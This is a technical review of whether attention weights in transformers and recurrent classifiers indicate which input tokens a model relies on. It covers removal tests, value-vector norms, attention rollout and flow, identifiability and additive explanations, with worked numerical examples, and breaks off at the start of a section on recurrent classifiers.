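# Attention weights as evidence of which tokens a transformer model relies on

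## Attention weights and what it means to rely on a token

Almost all current language models, including code models, are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or fragments of code, and holds one vector for each token's position. Attention moves information between these positions. For each position, it produces a set of attention weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1 and determine how much every position contributes to that position's new vector.

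Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for machine translation and mentioned, as a side benefit, that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". The model computes attention weights on every run, and each weight belongs to a token, so a heatmap of them over a sentence seems to show which words mattered. Many researchers read the weights of earlier, recurrent networks in the same way. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, stated the underlying assumption that words with high attention weights are "responsible for model outputs", and found no formal test of it. Testing it requires an account of what the weights do in the computation and a definition of "responsible" that an experiment can check.

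### One token through one layer

As an example, we follow the last token in the sentence "The film was a waste". Each layer receives a hidden state for each of the five positions. In the first layer, this is the token's embedding, which is a learned vector, plus an encoding of its position, because attention alone does not account for word order.

An attention head multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices, which gives each position a query, a key and a value vector. The head then compares the query of "waste" with the keys of all five positions, its own included. Each comparison is a dot product, divided by the square root of the key length $d_k$. The softmax function turns the five scores into positive shares that sum to 1, and the head's output for "waste" is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its share:

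$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. For all positions at once, with queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices, Vaswani and colleagues write the same thing as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

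Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the typical size of the scores from growing with the key length. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so with the original key length of 64 a typical score before division is around 8 in size. Suppose three positions have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the division, the scores would be 16, 8 and 0, and the first position would get more than 99.9% of the weight. When the weights are this concentrated, the softmax has almost no gradient, and training slows down.

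Because attention weights must sum to 1, each weight is relative to the weights on the other positions. When no position has useful information for a head, the weight often falls on the first token or a separator, which is then called an attention sink.

Each layer contains several heads side by side, each with its own three matrices. The original model had eight heads per layer and six encoder layers, so every ordered pair of tokens has 48 attention weights in the encoder alone. The five-token sentence has 1,200. Because "waste" has many attention weights, anyone who shows a single heatmap has to choose one head, average over heads or learn some combination of them.

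The layer joins the outputs of its heads end to end, multiplies the result by another learned matrix and adds the product to the hidden state that "waste" had on entry. This addition is called a residual connection, and it preserves the old vector as part of the sum. After a normalization step, a small feed-forward network transforms the vector, and a second residual connection adds the result. Normalization and the feed-forward network treat each position separately, so attention is the only place in a layer where information moves between positions. This is the best argument for taking the weights seriously. If every head in a layer gives position $j$ a weight of zero at position $i$, nothing from $j$ reaches $i$ in that layer. However, a nonzero weight does not guarantee that information from $j$ reaches $i$.

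### Encoders, decoders and the kinds of attention

Transformers come in three layouts. In an encoder, such as BERT, each position can draw on all positions, earlier and later. In a decoder, each position can draw only on itself and earlier ones, because the model generates text one token at a time. To enforce this, the model sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. Both layouts use self-attention, in which queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. In an encoder-decoder model, the original design for translation, the decoder also uses a second kind of attention, which takes queries from the text written so far and keys and values from the encoder's output. Each output word therefore distributes its weight over the words of the source sentence.

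Which attention weights a researcher examines depends on the model's architecture. Encoder classifiers often put a special classification token ([CLS]) at the front and compute the label from its final hidden state, so the natural choice is the attention from [CLS] to the other tokens. Image models also have such a token. *DCP-Prune* (2026), a method for discarding image patches, uses the attention from it as one of several importance scores. *FlowCut* (2025) reports that some patches receive high attention from [CLS] but carry little information, and describes a single layer's weights as a reasonable but insufficient criterion. A decoder makes its prediction at the last position, so the relevant weights are those from that position, or from each generated token, to the prompt. The recurrent classifiers that Jain and Wallace tested are simpler than any of these models, with one attention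 step and one weight per word.

### Reliance, defined by removal

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give the definition that most of the recent work shares: a set of tokens influences a model if removing them would substantially change what it generates. To rely on a token, in this sense, is to give a different output without it. The simplest test is leave-one-out. Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, who study language models turned into fast classifiers, write it for a unit $u_j$ of the input (a sentence, say, or a table row) as

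$$d_j = p(\hat{a} \mid x) - p(\hat{a} \mid x \setminus u_j)$$

where $\hat{a}$ is the answer the model gives on the full input $x$. Other versions compare log-probabilities, or remove a whole subset of tokens and apply any measure of distance between the two outputs, as *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) does when it removes a planted hint from a multiple-choice question.

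Gradient-based importance estimates how much a model relies on a token by measuring how fast the output changes as the token's embedding changes. It takes less compute than leave-one-out because it needs one backward pass instead of a run of the model for each token. However, it describes the effect of very small changes to the embedding, whereas removing a word is a large change.

The removal definition is clear but incomplete. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, note that every method in this family requires three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to explain, and how to summarize the influence. The first choice causes the most trouble with text. A researcher can delete a token, overwrite it with a mask token, set its embedding to zero, average over plausible substitutes, or leave it in place and block all attention to it. These methods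 affect the rest of the input differently. Deletion, for example, shifts the position of every later token. In a small example from *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022), deleting the word "is" raised an attention weight between its neighbours to 0.12, while replacing it with an unknown-word token raised the same weight only to 0.08. Blocking attention avoids the shift, which is why *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses it.

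In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) trained ten copies each of BERT and its relative RoBERTa on two classification datasets, removed the same random tokens in five different ways, and compared accuracy. Blocking attention and inserting mask tokens reduced accuracy the least. On film-review sentences, BERT's accuracy fell by up to 10.45 points more with zero embeddings than with mask tokens, and RoBERTa's fell by up to 4.72 points more with deletion than with blocked attention. Since the removed tokens were the same, these differences must come from how the models respond to each removal method.

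Removing a token may change the output mainly because the altered input is unlike anything in training, rather than because of the lost information. Hase and colleagues think this old objection is slightly misdirected, since in any one fixed model the removal certainly caused the change. They worry instead that training never shaped the model's response to such inputs, so accidents like the random starting weights help determine which tokens look important. They propose including inputs with missing tokens in training. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average, made the models up to 22.9 points more robust to removal, and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods. It also produces a different model, so it doesn't help explain one already in use.

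For models as they stand, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, recommend removing tokens in more than one way. They keep the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest, remove the rest, and measure the win rate, which is how often the kept tokens preserve the prediction better than random sets of the same size. In their example, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", attention ranks "gorgeous" and "seductive" highest. This pair beats 92% of random sets when they delete the other words, but 68% when they replace them with words from other reviews. Changing the removal method moved attention across their threshold for positive evidence in only five of 28 combinations of model and dataset. In the worst case, for one Llama model on a sentence-inference task, the win rate fell from 86.4% to 42.6%, which is worse than chance.

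Even a perfect way to remove tokens would leave another gap in the definition, because two sentences can state the same fact. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so each looks unimportant by itself, but removing both makes the answer fail. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, looked for this in long documents with charts and tables. One question was what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The figure, 92%, appears in a chart and in the text on the same page, and again in a chart and a sentence 27 pages later. Across four models, between 41% and 56% of correct answers to questions with such copies survived when the officially annotated location was masked but failed once every known copy was removed. The samples are small, 25 to 32 questions per model, but the effect is large in all four.

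Yuan and colleagues draw a distinction that is also useful for attention. Removing one region tests whether that region is necessary, while removing all copies of a fact tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither test shows which copy the model used. Attention weights might help answer that question, if they turn out to be trustworthy.

In the reverse case, two tokens decide an output only in combination, so removing either one looks decisive. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) planted invented words in a classifier's training data: one that decides a label alone, two that are interchangeable, and two that work only together. In the trained model, only the interchangeable pair worked as planted. So even a researcher who writes the rule into the data can't assume that the model relies on the tokens as the rule suggests.

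Some passages contain the answer but don't affect the model's output, because the model learned the fact in training. Removing such a passage wouldn't change the answer, so by the removal definition the model doesn't rely on it, and that seems right. But a reader may want to know where the document supports the answer. Cheng and colleagues distinguish this from reliance and look for evidence relevant to the question, whether or not the model used it.

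### Faithfulness and plausibility

The same distinction applies to evaluating explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind the model's output, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A persuasive explanation that misrepresents how the model reached its prediction leaves the judge worse off than no explanation would.

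Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the highlights on content words and make better decisions, even though the highlights were random.

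Some data support this. When Basu and Chakraborty compared their faithfulness score with the overlap between highlighted tokens and human annotations, the absolute correlation was below 0.04 for all three models they plotted. With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a weak relationship but not a strong one.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simpler than the model will fail on some input, so a single counterexample is weak evidence that a method is unfaithful.

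### The measures

Experiments on attention compare rankings, outputs and sets of weights. Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, compares two rankings of the same $n$ tokens. It is the number of token pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite order, all divided by the total number of pairs, $n(n-1)/2$. It ranges from −1 to 1. If attention ranks four words *waste, film, was, a* and leave-one-out ranks them *waste, was, film, a*, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so $\tau = (5-1)/6 = 0.67$.

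Kendall's $\tau$ is less informative on long texts, where most words hardly matter and their order is close to arbitrary. Two rankings of 100 words that agree exactly on the top three and are random below that have an expected $\tau$ of only about 0.06. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but reply that the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was considerably higher on most of their datasets.

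Total variation distance compares two outputs. For two probability distributions over the same labels,

$$\mathrm{TVD}(y, y') = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |y_i - y'_i|$$

so a classifier that moves from 90% positive to 60% positive has moved by 0.3. To compare two sets of attention weights, Jain and Wallace use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It takes the average of the two distributions, $m = \frac{1}{2}(\alpha + \beta)$, and measures how far each lies from it:

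$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha,\beta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \alpha_j \log\frac{\alpha_j}{m_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \beta_j \log\frac{\beta_j}{m_j}$$

Each sum is a Kullback-Leibler divergence. Computed directly between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, this divergence is infinite if $\beta$ is zero anywhere that $\alpha$ is not. Comparing each set of weights with their average prevents this and makes the result symmetric, as *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (2026) explains. With natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.69, which occurs when no token has nonzero weight in both sets. Weights of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 give 0.31.

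Two further measures test importance scores directly by removing parts of the input. The top-$k$ drop is the fall in the log-probability of the model's answer when the $k$ highest-scoring parts are removed. The linear datamodeling score, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues take from earlier work, uses many random removals. For each removal, the scores of the remaining parts are added up and the sum is treated as a prediction. The measure is the Spearman rank correlation (an ordinary correlation between ranks) between these predictions and the probabilities the model actually gives.

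As an invented example of both, suppose a model reads three sentences: (A) "The ferry leaves at nine on weekdays." (B) "Tickets cost four euros." (C) "On Sundays it leaves at ten." Asked when the ferry leaves on Sunday, the model answers "ten". The attention weights for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the leave-one-out scores are 0.08, 0.02 and 0.72.

| Removed | Probability of "ten" | Attention scores left | Leave-one-out scores left |
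|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| A | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| A and B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

Attention ranks A first, and removing A lowers the log-probability by $\ln 0.80 - \ln 0.72 = 0.11$. Leave-one-out ranks C first, and removing C lowers it by $\ln 0.80 - \ln 0.08 = 2.30$. The datamodeling score compares each method's ordering of the four removals with the ordering by the model's probability, which from highest to lowest is B; A; A and B; C. The leave-one-out sums give the same order, for a correlation of 1. The attention sums give B; C; A; A and B, for a correlation of 0.4. Attention gets the top sentence wrong but still has a positive score because it correctly gives B little weight.

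Sums of fixed scores can't represent redundancy between sentences. If we change B to "The Sunday boat is the ten o'clock one," removing B or C alone does almost nothing, but removing both ruins the answer. No pair of fixed scores can add up to match these effects. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the independence of contributions as an assumption behind every heatmap, but they don't endorse it.

### From a high weight to reliance

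*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) gives a typical case of the reading under dispute. A question-answering model processes "John travelled to the garden", the largest attention weight falls on "garden", and an observer concludes that "garden" was crucial to the answer. Written out, the inference has three steps:

1. A position receives a high attention weight.
2. Therefore the head takes much of its information from that position.
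3. Therefore the model relies on the input token at that position.

The first step is an undisputed observation. The second follows from it only if the value vectors are of similar length, since a large weight on a very short vector contributes little. The third also requires that the hidden state at the position of "garden" still be mainly about "garden", although in every layer after the first it may already contain information from other words. Bastings and Filippova (2020) make this their main objection in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, arguing that a weight describes one point in the computation, while methods such as gradients usually follow the whole path from input to output. The rest of the network must also use what the head collected, and the same information must not be available from another head or a second mention of the garden.

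The conclusion can still be true when one of these conditions fails. Weights might track reliance across many inputs for indirect reasons, or only in some heads. Cohen-Wang and colleagues pursue the second possibility, using removal experiments to learn how much to trust each head. Success would show that the weights carry information about reliance, but it would leave open whether a high weight in any particular head means that the model relies on the token, as the observer of "garden" inferred.

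## What the arithmetic of attention leaves out of the weights

A heatmap leaves out the value vectors, and these can reverse the ranking of tokens even inside a single attention head.

Suppose a head gives three tokens the weights 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and their value vectors are (0.1, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 6). The output is

$$0.70\,(0.1, 0) + 0.20\,(0.5, 0) + 0.10\,(0, 6) = (0.17,\ 0.60)$$

Suppose also that the next step in the model reads only the second coordinate. All of the 0.60 comes from the third token, which has the lowest weight. If a researcher blocks attention to one token, the softmax shares out its weight among the others in proportion, with these results:

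| Removed | Weights of the remaining tokens | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.60 |
| first token | 0.67, 0.33 | 2.00 |
| second token | 0.88, 0.13 | 0.75 |
| third token | 0.78, 0.22 | 0 |

Removing the third token reduces the reading to 0. Removing the first has a larger effect, although that token contributes nothing to the second coordinate. The first token has 70% of the weight, so removing it raises the third token's weight from 0.10 to 0.33. By the removal definition, the model relies on the first token, and a heatmap would rank it correctly. But the heatmap would mislead a reader who wanted to know which token the 0.60 came from.

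### The length and direction of value vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the whole product. They rewrote the head's output at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O$$

where $x_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value vector, and $W^O$ is this head's part of the matrix that the layer applies after joining its heads. Their measure of a token's contribution is the length of its term in the sum, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$. If $W^O$ changes nothing, the three tokens above score 0.07, 0.10 and 0.60, so the third comes out first.

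They applied this norm-based analysis to BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. On average, the standard deviation of the length of $f(x)$ within a head was 22% of its mean. A spread of that size would rarely reorder tokens whose weights differ severalfold, but it matters because length is related to weight for some tokens. For the separator token that BERT places after each passage, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the heads that gave it the most weight mostly gave it short vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for periods and commas, and only −0.06 for all other tokens.

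Earlier work that looked only at attention weights found that BERT attends heavily to separators and punctuation, but the norm-based measure showed that these tokens contribute little. Rarer words also had longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length, while frequency rank and attention weight were almost unrelated (0.06). BERT therefore discounts common words through vector length, which attention heatmaps don't show.

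Kobayashi and colleagues also tested both measures on a German-to-English translation model, matching each English word to the German word with the highest score. In the best layer, the error rate against reference alignments was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with norms. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for norms, because a reference alignment records which words translate each other, and a model may also use other words.

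In newer models the lengths can vary much more. *KVCompose* (2025), which presents a method for shrinking the store of keys and values that a language model keeps while it generates text, reports differences of up to about a hundredfold between tokens. Multiplying the attention weights by these lengths to choose which tokens to discard brought modest gains for Qwen models in some configurations and clearly lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, although it ought to be a better guide than the weights alone.

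One possible reason is that a long vector can point in a direction that makes no difference. In the three-token example, if the next step used the first coordinate instead, the third token would have the largest norm but contribute nothing to the 0.17. *Contribution Weights* (2026) therefore includes the direction of the value vectors as well as their length. In LLaMA models, attention overstated the first token's contribution. Including length reduced the overstatement, and including direction reduced it further. The product of relative length and directional similarity accounted for 72.5% of the variance in the first token's contribution.

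All of these measures describe what a head adds to the existing hidden state, but not the hidden state itself. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended their analysis to the residual connection and the normalization step. When they included both, they found that other tokens affected the hidden states less than earlier analyses had assumed. They suggest this is why researchers can often discard a model's learned attention patterns without much loss of performance.

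### Positions are not words

A heatmap of layer 8 labels each position with its input word, such as "garden", although the seven earlier layers have already mixed information from other positions into the hidden states there.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) estimated how mixed these states are. They used gradients to measure how sensitive each hidden state in BERT was to each input embedding, then divided by the total to get shares. A position's own word had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. At 30% of positions in the last two layers, a different word had the largest share.

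In the same experiments, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from hidden states back to input embeddings and picked the nearest word in the same sentence. Even in the last layer, this recovered the right word for 93% of tokens. A heatmap can therefore probably still label the position of "garden" with that word in layer 8, but a weight of 0.6 on that position doesn't mean that 60% of anything came from the word "garden".

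Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing the weights back to the input. Attention rollout first averages the heads of each layer into one matrix $W^{(l)}$ and allows for the residual connection by mixing in the identity matrix $I$, which stands for each position keeping its own vector. It then multiplies the layers together:

$$A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}W^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(1)}$$

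The entry $R_{ij}$ is the share of input token $j$ in position $i$ after the last layer. The matrix product multiplies the weights along each path from $j$ to $i$ and adds up the results.

A hypothetical two-layer model has a classification token and two words, A and B, as input. In layer 1, the classification token and B each give all their weight to themselves, while A gives 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to B. In layer 2, the classification token gives 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B, so the heatmap for that layer shows nine times as much weight on A as on B. Rollout mixes each layer's weights equally with the identity matrix, which changes the classification token's layer 2 weights on A and B to 0.45 and 0.05, and A's layer 1 weights to 0.6 for itself and 0.4 for B. Rollout then gives A a share of $0.45 \times 0.6 = 0.27$ and B a share of $0.45 \times 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.23$, because most of the apparent preference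 for A was information about B that had passed through A's position.

Attention flow uses the same network of weights but treats each one as the capacity of a pipe. For each input token, it computes the largest amount that could pass between that token and the final position. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest link, so A gets 0.45 and B gets $0.40 + 0.05 = 0.45$. Flow scores don't sum to 1, because the method computes each token's score separately, and they take much longer to compute on long texts.

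To test both methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural after a phrase like "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word token, recorded the effect on the probability of the correct answer, and compared the effects with the attention from the classification token. The average rank correlation was 0.29 with the last layer's raw weights, 0.71 with rollout and 0.70 with flow. The first layer's raw weights gave 0.69, which fits the diagnosis, since positions in that layer still hold only their own words.

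The improvement was much smaller on sentiment classification, a more ordinary task. Across 100 samples from a DistilBERT classifier, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for the last layer's raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

Rollout corrects for mixing but simplifies much of the rest of the layer. It treats every value vector as equally large and equally useful, ignores the feed-forward network and normalization, and fixes the residual connection's share at one half. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge making many simplifying assumptions. They tested only encoders and warn that in a decoder both methods will favour early tokens, because every later position can draw on them. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses the method, but only to describe how attention would spread information under the rollout approximation, not how the hidden states actually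 develop.

According to *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026), rollout over the 24 layers of the image model DINOv2-L gives nearly the same mixture of inputs for every position. The difference between rows measures 0.0022, where zero would mean that all rows are equal. Yet the model's patch vectors work well for labelling individual pixels and estimating depth, so its hidden states must differ from patch to patch. Those differences must come from the parts of the computation that rollout omits or simplifies.

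The assumption that the residual share is fixed at one half is the easiest to replace. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) measures the share in each layer of several language models, including Qwen3 and Falcon, and builds a rollout from the measured values, though this doesn't address the other omissions.

### Different weights, same output

Different attention weights can also produce the same output, even in a single head in the first layer. Suppose three tokens have one-dimensional value vectors of 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A heatmap of the first set would highlight the middle token and a heatmap of the second would highlight the outer two, but the rest of the model receives the same number from the head.

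Brunner and colleagues proved that this is the normal situation for long inputs. Each position has one weight for every token, so with 512 tokens it has 512 weights. Keeping the head's output fixed imposes at most as many conditions as the value vectors have dimensions, typically 64. Keeping the sum of the weights at 1 imposes one more. That leaves at least

$$512 - 64 - 1 = 447$$

independent directions in which the weights can change without any change in the output. The new weights must also be non-negative. This is rarely an obstacle, because the softmax makes every weight greater than zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them all positive. In the terms of the proof, the weights are not identifiable, meaning that nobody could work them out from the head's output.

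Brunner and colleagues split the attention weights into a part that cancels out in the output and a remainder, which they call effective attention. When the input has no more tokens than the value vectors have dimensions, generally nothing cancels, so raw and effective attention are the same. Beyond that length, the correlation between them falls as the text gets longer. In BERT's middle layers, raw attention has a large peak on the separator token that is absent from effective attention, which agrees with the norm-based analysis.

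Effective attention weights can be negative and don't always sum to 1. In the example with values 1, 2 and 3, they are about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43 for both sets of raw weights. This ranks the third token first, although neither set of raw weights gives it the single highest weight. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) changes the calculation so that the weights do sum to 1, which gives each token one third in this example. The raw, effective and corrected weights therefore give three different rankings for the same head output.

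In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) found a gap in the proof. It shows that other weights would give the same output, but not that the head could have produced them. A head computes its scores from queries and keys, so with 64-dimensional keys the full table of scores has a rank of at most 64, meaning that every row is a combination of the same 64 or fewer basic patterns. The alternative weights would have to come from a table with the same restriction.

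They tested this on film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they generated 1,000 alternative sets of weights that met all of Brunner and colleagues' conditions, then calculated the scores needed to produce each set. Every matrix of scores had a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of the alternatives.

Counting the unknowns suggests why. If the keys and values stay fixed, a position can change its weights only through its query, which has 64 numbers, and the output it must match also has 64. This usually prevents gradual changes of the kind the proof describes, let alone 447 independent ones. But random sampling can't rule out every alternative, and Bhardwaj and colleagues still think the weights are prone to being non-unique. Their more thorough remedy is to make the value vectors as long as the longest input. In a small one-layer model with the usual key size,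 this version was more accurate than the standard one on all ten classification datasets they tried, though it also had more parameters.

Experiments that swap a trained model's weights for others raise the same question of what a model could have produced. For reliance, there is also a simpler reason to doubt the objection. Two sets of weights that give the same output on the full text can give different outputs when a token is removed. With values 1, 2 and 3, removing the third token moves the output from 2 to 1.75 under the first set of weights and to 1.33 under the second. The raw weights therefore contain information about removal that the output lacks. Effective attention is identical for both sets, so it discards that information.

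### Attention and post-hoc explanations in a small model

Most of the dispute over attention concerns how it compares with post-hoc explanations, which researchers compute from a trained model by taking gradients or altering the input. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) analyzed a model small enough that they could derive the differences by hand. The model has one attention layer, computes the classification token's weights over the text, and passes the head outputs directly to a linear classifier, without residual connections or a feed-forward network.

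For a single head, the gradient of the classifier's score $f$ with respect to the embedding $e_t$ of token $t$ is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\left[W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,W_\ell\Big(v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s v_s\Big)W_k^\top q\right]$$

Here $W_v$ and $W_k$ produce the values and keys, $W_\ell$ is the final linear layer, $q$ is the classification token's query and $d$ is the key length. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the token's value vector. The second is the effect of changing its attention weight, which matters only if its value vector differs from the weighted average of the value vectors.

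The attention weight multiplies everything, and the first term in the brackets is the same for all tokens. Some correlation between attention and gradients is therefore built into this model, so finding one is weak evidence that attention is faithful. Lopardo and colleagues caution that the relationship may not hold in deeper models. Kobayashi and colleagues raised a related problem in 2020. The gradient of a weighted sum with respect to one of its vectors is just the weight, so gradients, like heatmaps, can fail to reflect the size of the vectors. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the embedding, which takes size into account.

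The other method they analyse is LIME, which replaces random sets of words with an unknown-word token, runs the model on each altered text, and fits a linear model to the results. The coefficients are the explanation. For a text with no repeated words and a large number of positions, the coefficient of token $t$ is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\,W_\ell\,(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha_{h,t} v_{h,t})$$

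where $h$ marks the unknown-word token in the same position. This includes the weight, the value vector and what the final layer does with them. If $W_\ell v_t = 0$, the final layer ignores the token's contribution, and $\alpha_t$ drops out of the formula however large it is. The coefficient can also be negative, whereas an attention weight never is. In a review that Lopardo and colleagues use as an illustration, attention puts "popular" above every other word, in disagreement with all the post-hoc methods. All the methods pick out "questionable" as significant, but only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the embedding show that it counts against a positive rating.

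In the three-token example, the first token has a weight of 0.70 and $W_\ell v_t = 0$. Replacing it with an unknown-word token that has the same score and a value vector of zero leaves the reading at 0.60. Deleting the first token instead raises the reading to 2.00. The formula omits effects like this one from deletion because LIME replaces tokens and because the formula also assumes that no position holds a large share of the weight.

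Lopardo and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods give more useful insight than attention weights. Their formulas support this when the comparison is with attention weights alone. But the main term in LIME's coefficient, $\alpha_t W_\ell v_t$, is an attention weight multiplied by two other known quantities. In a one-layer model, anyone with the model's weights can compute this term directly, without altering the text. Post-hoc methods have a greater advantage in deep models, where no such short formula exists, but the derivation does not extend to those models.

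### The additive assumption

LIME adds up one score per token to approximate the model's output. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, proved that a transformer without position encodings cannot work this way, apart from trivial cases such as a constant output. An additive model has the form

$$F(t_1, \ldots, t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(t_i)$$

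If a text contains only the word "perfect", repeated one, two or ten times, an additive model that gives the word a score of 1.5 adds 1.5 to its output for each copy. In a transformer, every copy has the same value vector and the attention weights sum to 1, so an attention head returns the same average for any number of copies. Later layers then receive identical inputs, so the final output can't depend on the number of copies.

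Real transformers encode position, which in principle lets them tell these texts apart. Leemann and colleagues reply that the feed-forward network would then have to undo the softmax for every possible input, which they consider unachievable for networks of reasonable size. They trained ordinary BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models on artificial texts of about 15 words in which each word had a fixed score. On repetitions of "perfect", the transformers gave almost constant outputs, while simple fully connected networks came close to the correct line. Texts with one repeated word would have been very rare in the training data, which made the test demanding for both kinds of network.

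The problem also appears without repetition. In the three-token example, removing the tokens one at a time gives scores of −1.40, −0.15 and 0.60. Removing the first two together leaves all the weight on the third token and raises the reading from 0.60 to 6.00. If the scores were additive, the reading would rise only to 2.15.

This objection applies to most alternatives to attention weights. SHAP, which averages a token's effect over many subsets of the other tokens, divides the output into one score per token. Gradients describe a linear approximation, and people commonly read the scores of other methods as amounts to add or subtract. In the experiment with fixed word scores, SHAP explanations of BERT and GPT-2 gave "perfect" too much credit in short texts and too little in long ones. The objection doesn't apply to a single leave-one-out score, which measures the effect of actually removing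 a token, but adding such scores together introduces the error.

Leemann and colleagues propose giving each token two scores, a value $v$ and an importance $s$:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s(t_i))}{\sum_j \exp(s(t_j))}$$

They call this model SLALOM. It has the same form as an attention head whose value vectors are single numbers, but they fit the scores to the transformer's outputs on many short or altered texts, without using its attention weights. In one film review, "the" received a positive value and a very low importance, so it would raise the prediction by itself but has almost no effect next to other words.

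In a test that removed up to ten random tokens from real reviews and predicted the change in output, the most accurate version of SLALOM had up to 70% less squared error than the best additive method. The gap nearly closed in a test that used only how each method ranked the tokens, where SLALOM and SHAP tied with an average error score of 0.032, LIME scored 0.094 and plain gradients scored 0.537. An additive method can therefore rank tokens well and still be wrong about how much the output will change. The methods also differ enough that a disagreement between attention and one of them doesn't by itself show which is wrong.

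## Experiments on recurrent text classifiers, 2019 to 2020

The dispute over attention as explanation began with experiments on small text classifiers, mostly recurrent networks with a single attention layer. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates its hidden state at each step. Most of these models were bidirectional LSTMs (BiLSTMs), which read the text in both directions, so the hidden state at any word can hold information from the whole text. The attention layer gives each hidden state one weight, and an output layer turns the weighted sum into a prediction. With two classes, the whole last step is

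$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big), \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state at word $t$, $\theta$ holds the output layer's parameters and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The score $s_t$ measures how strongly the hidden state at word $t$ favours the positive class.

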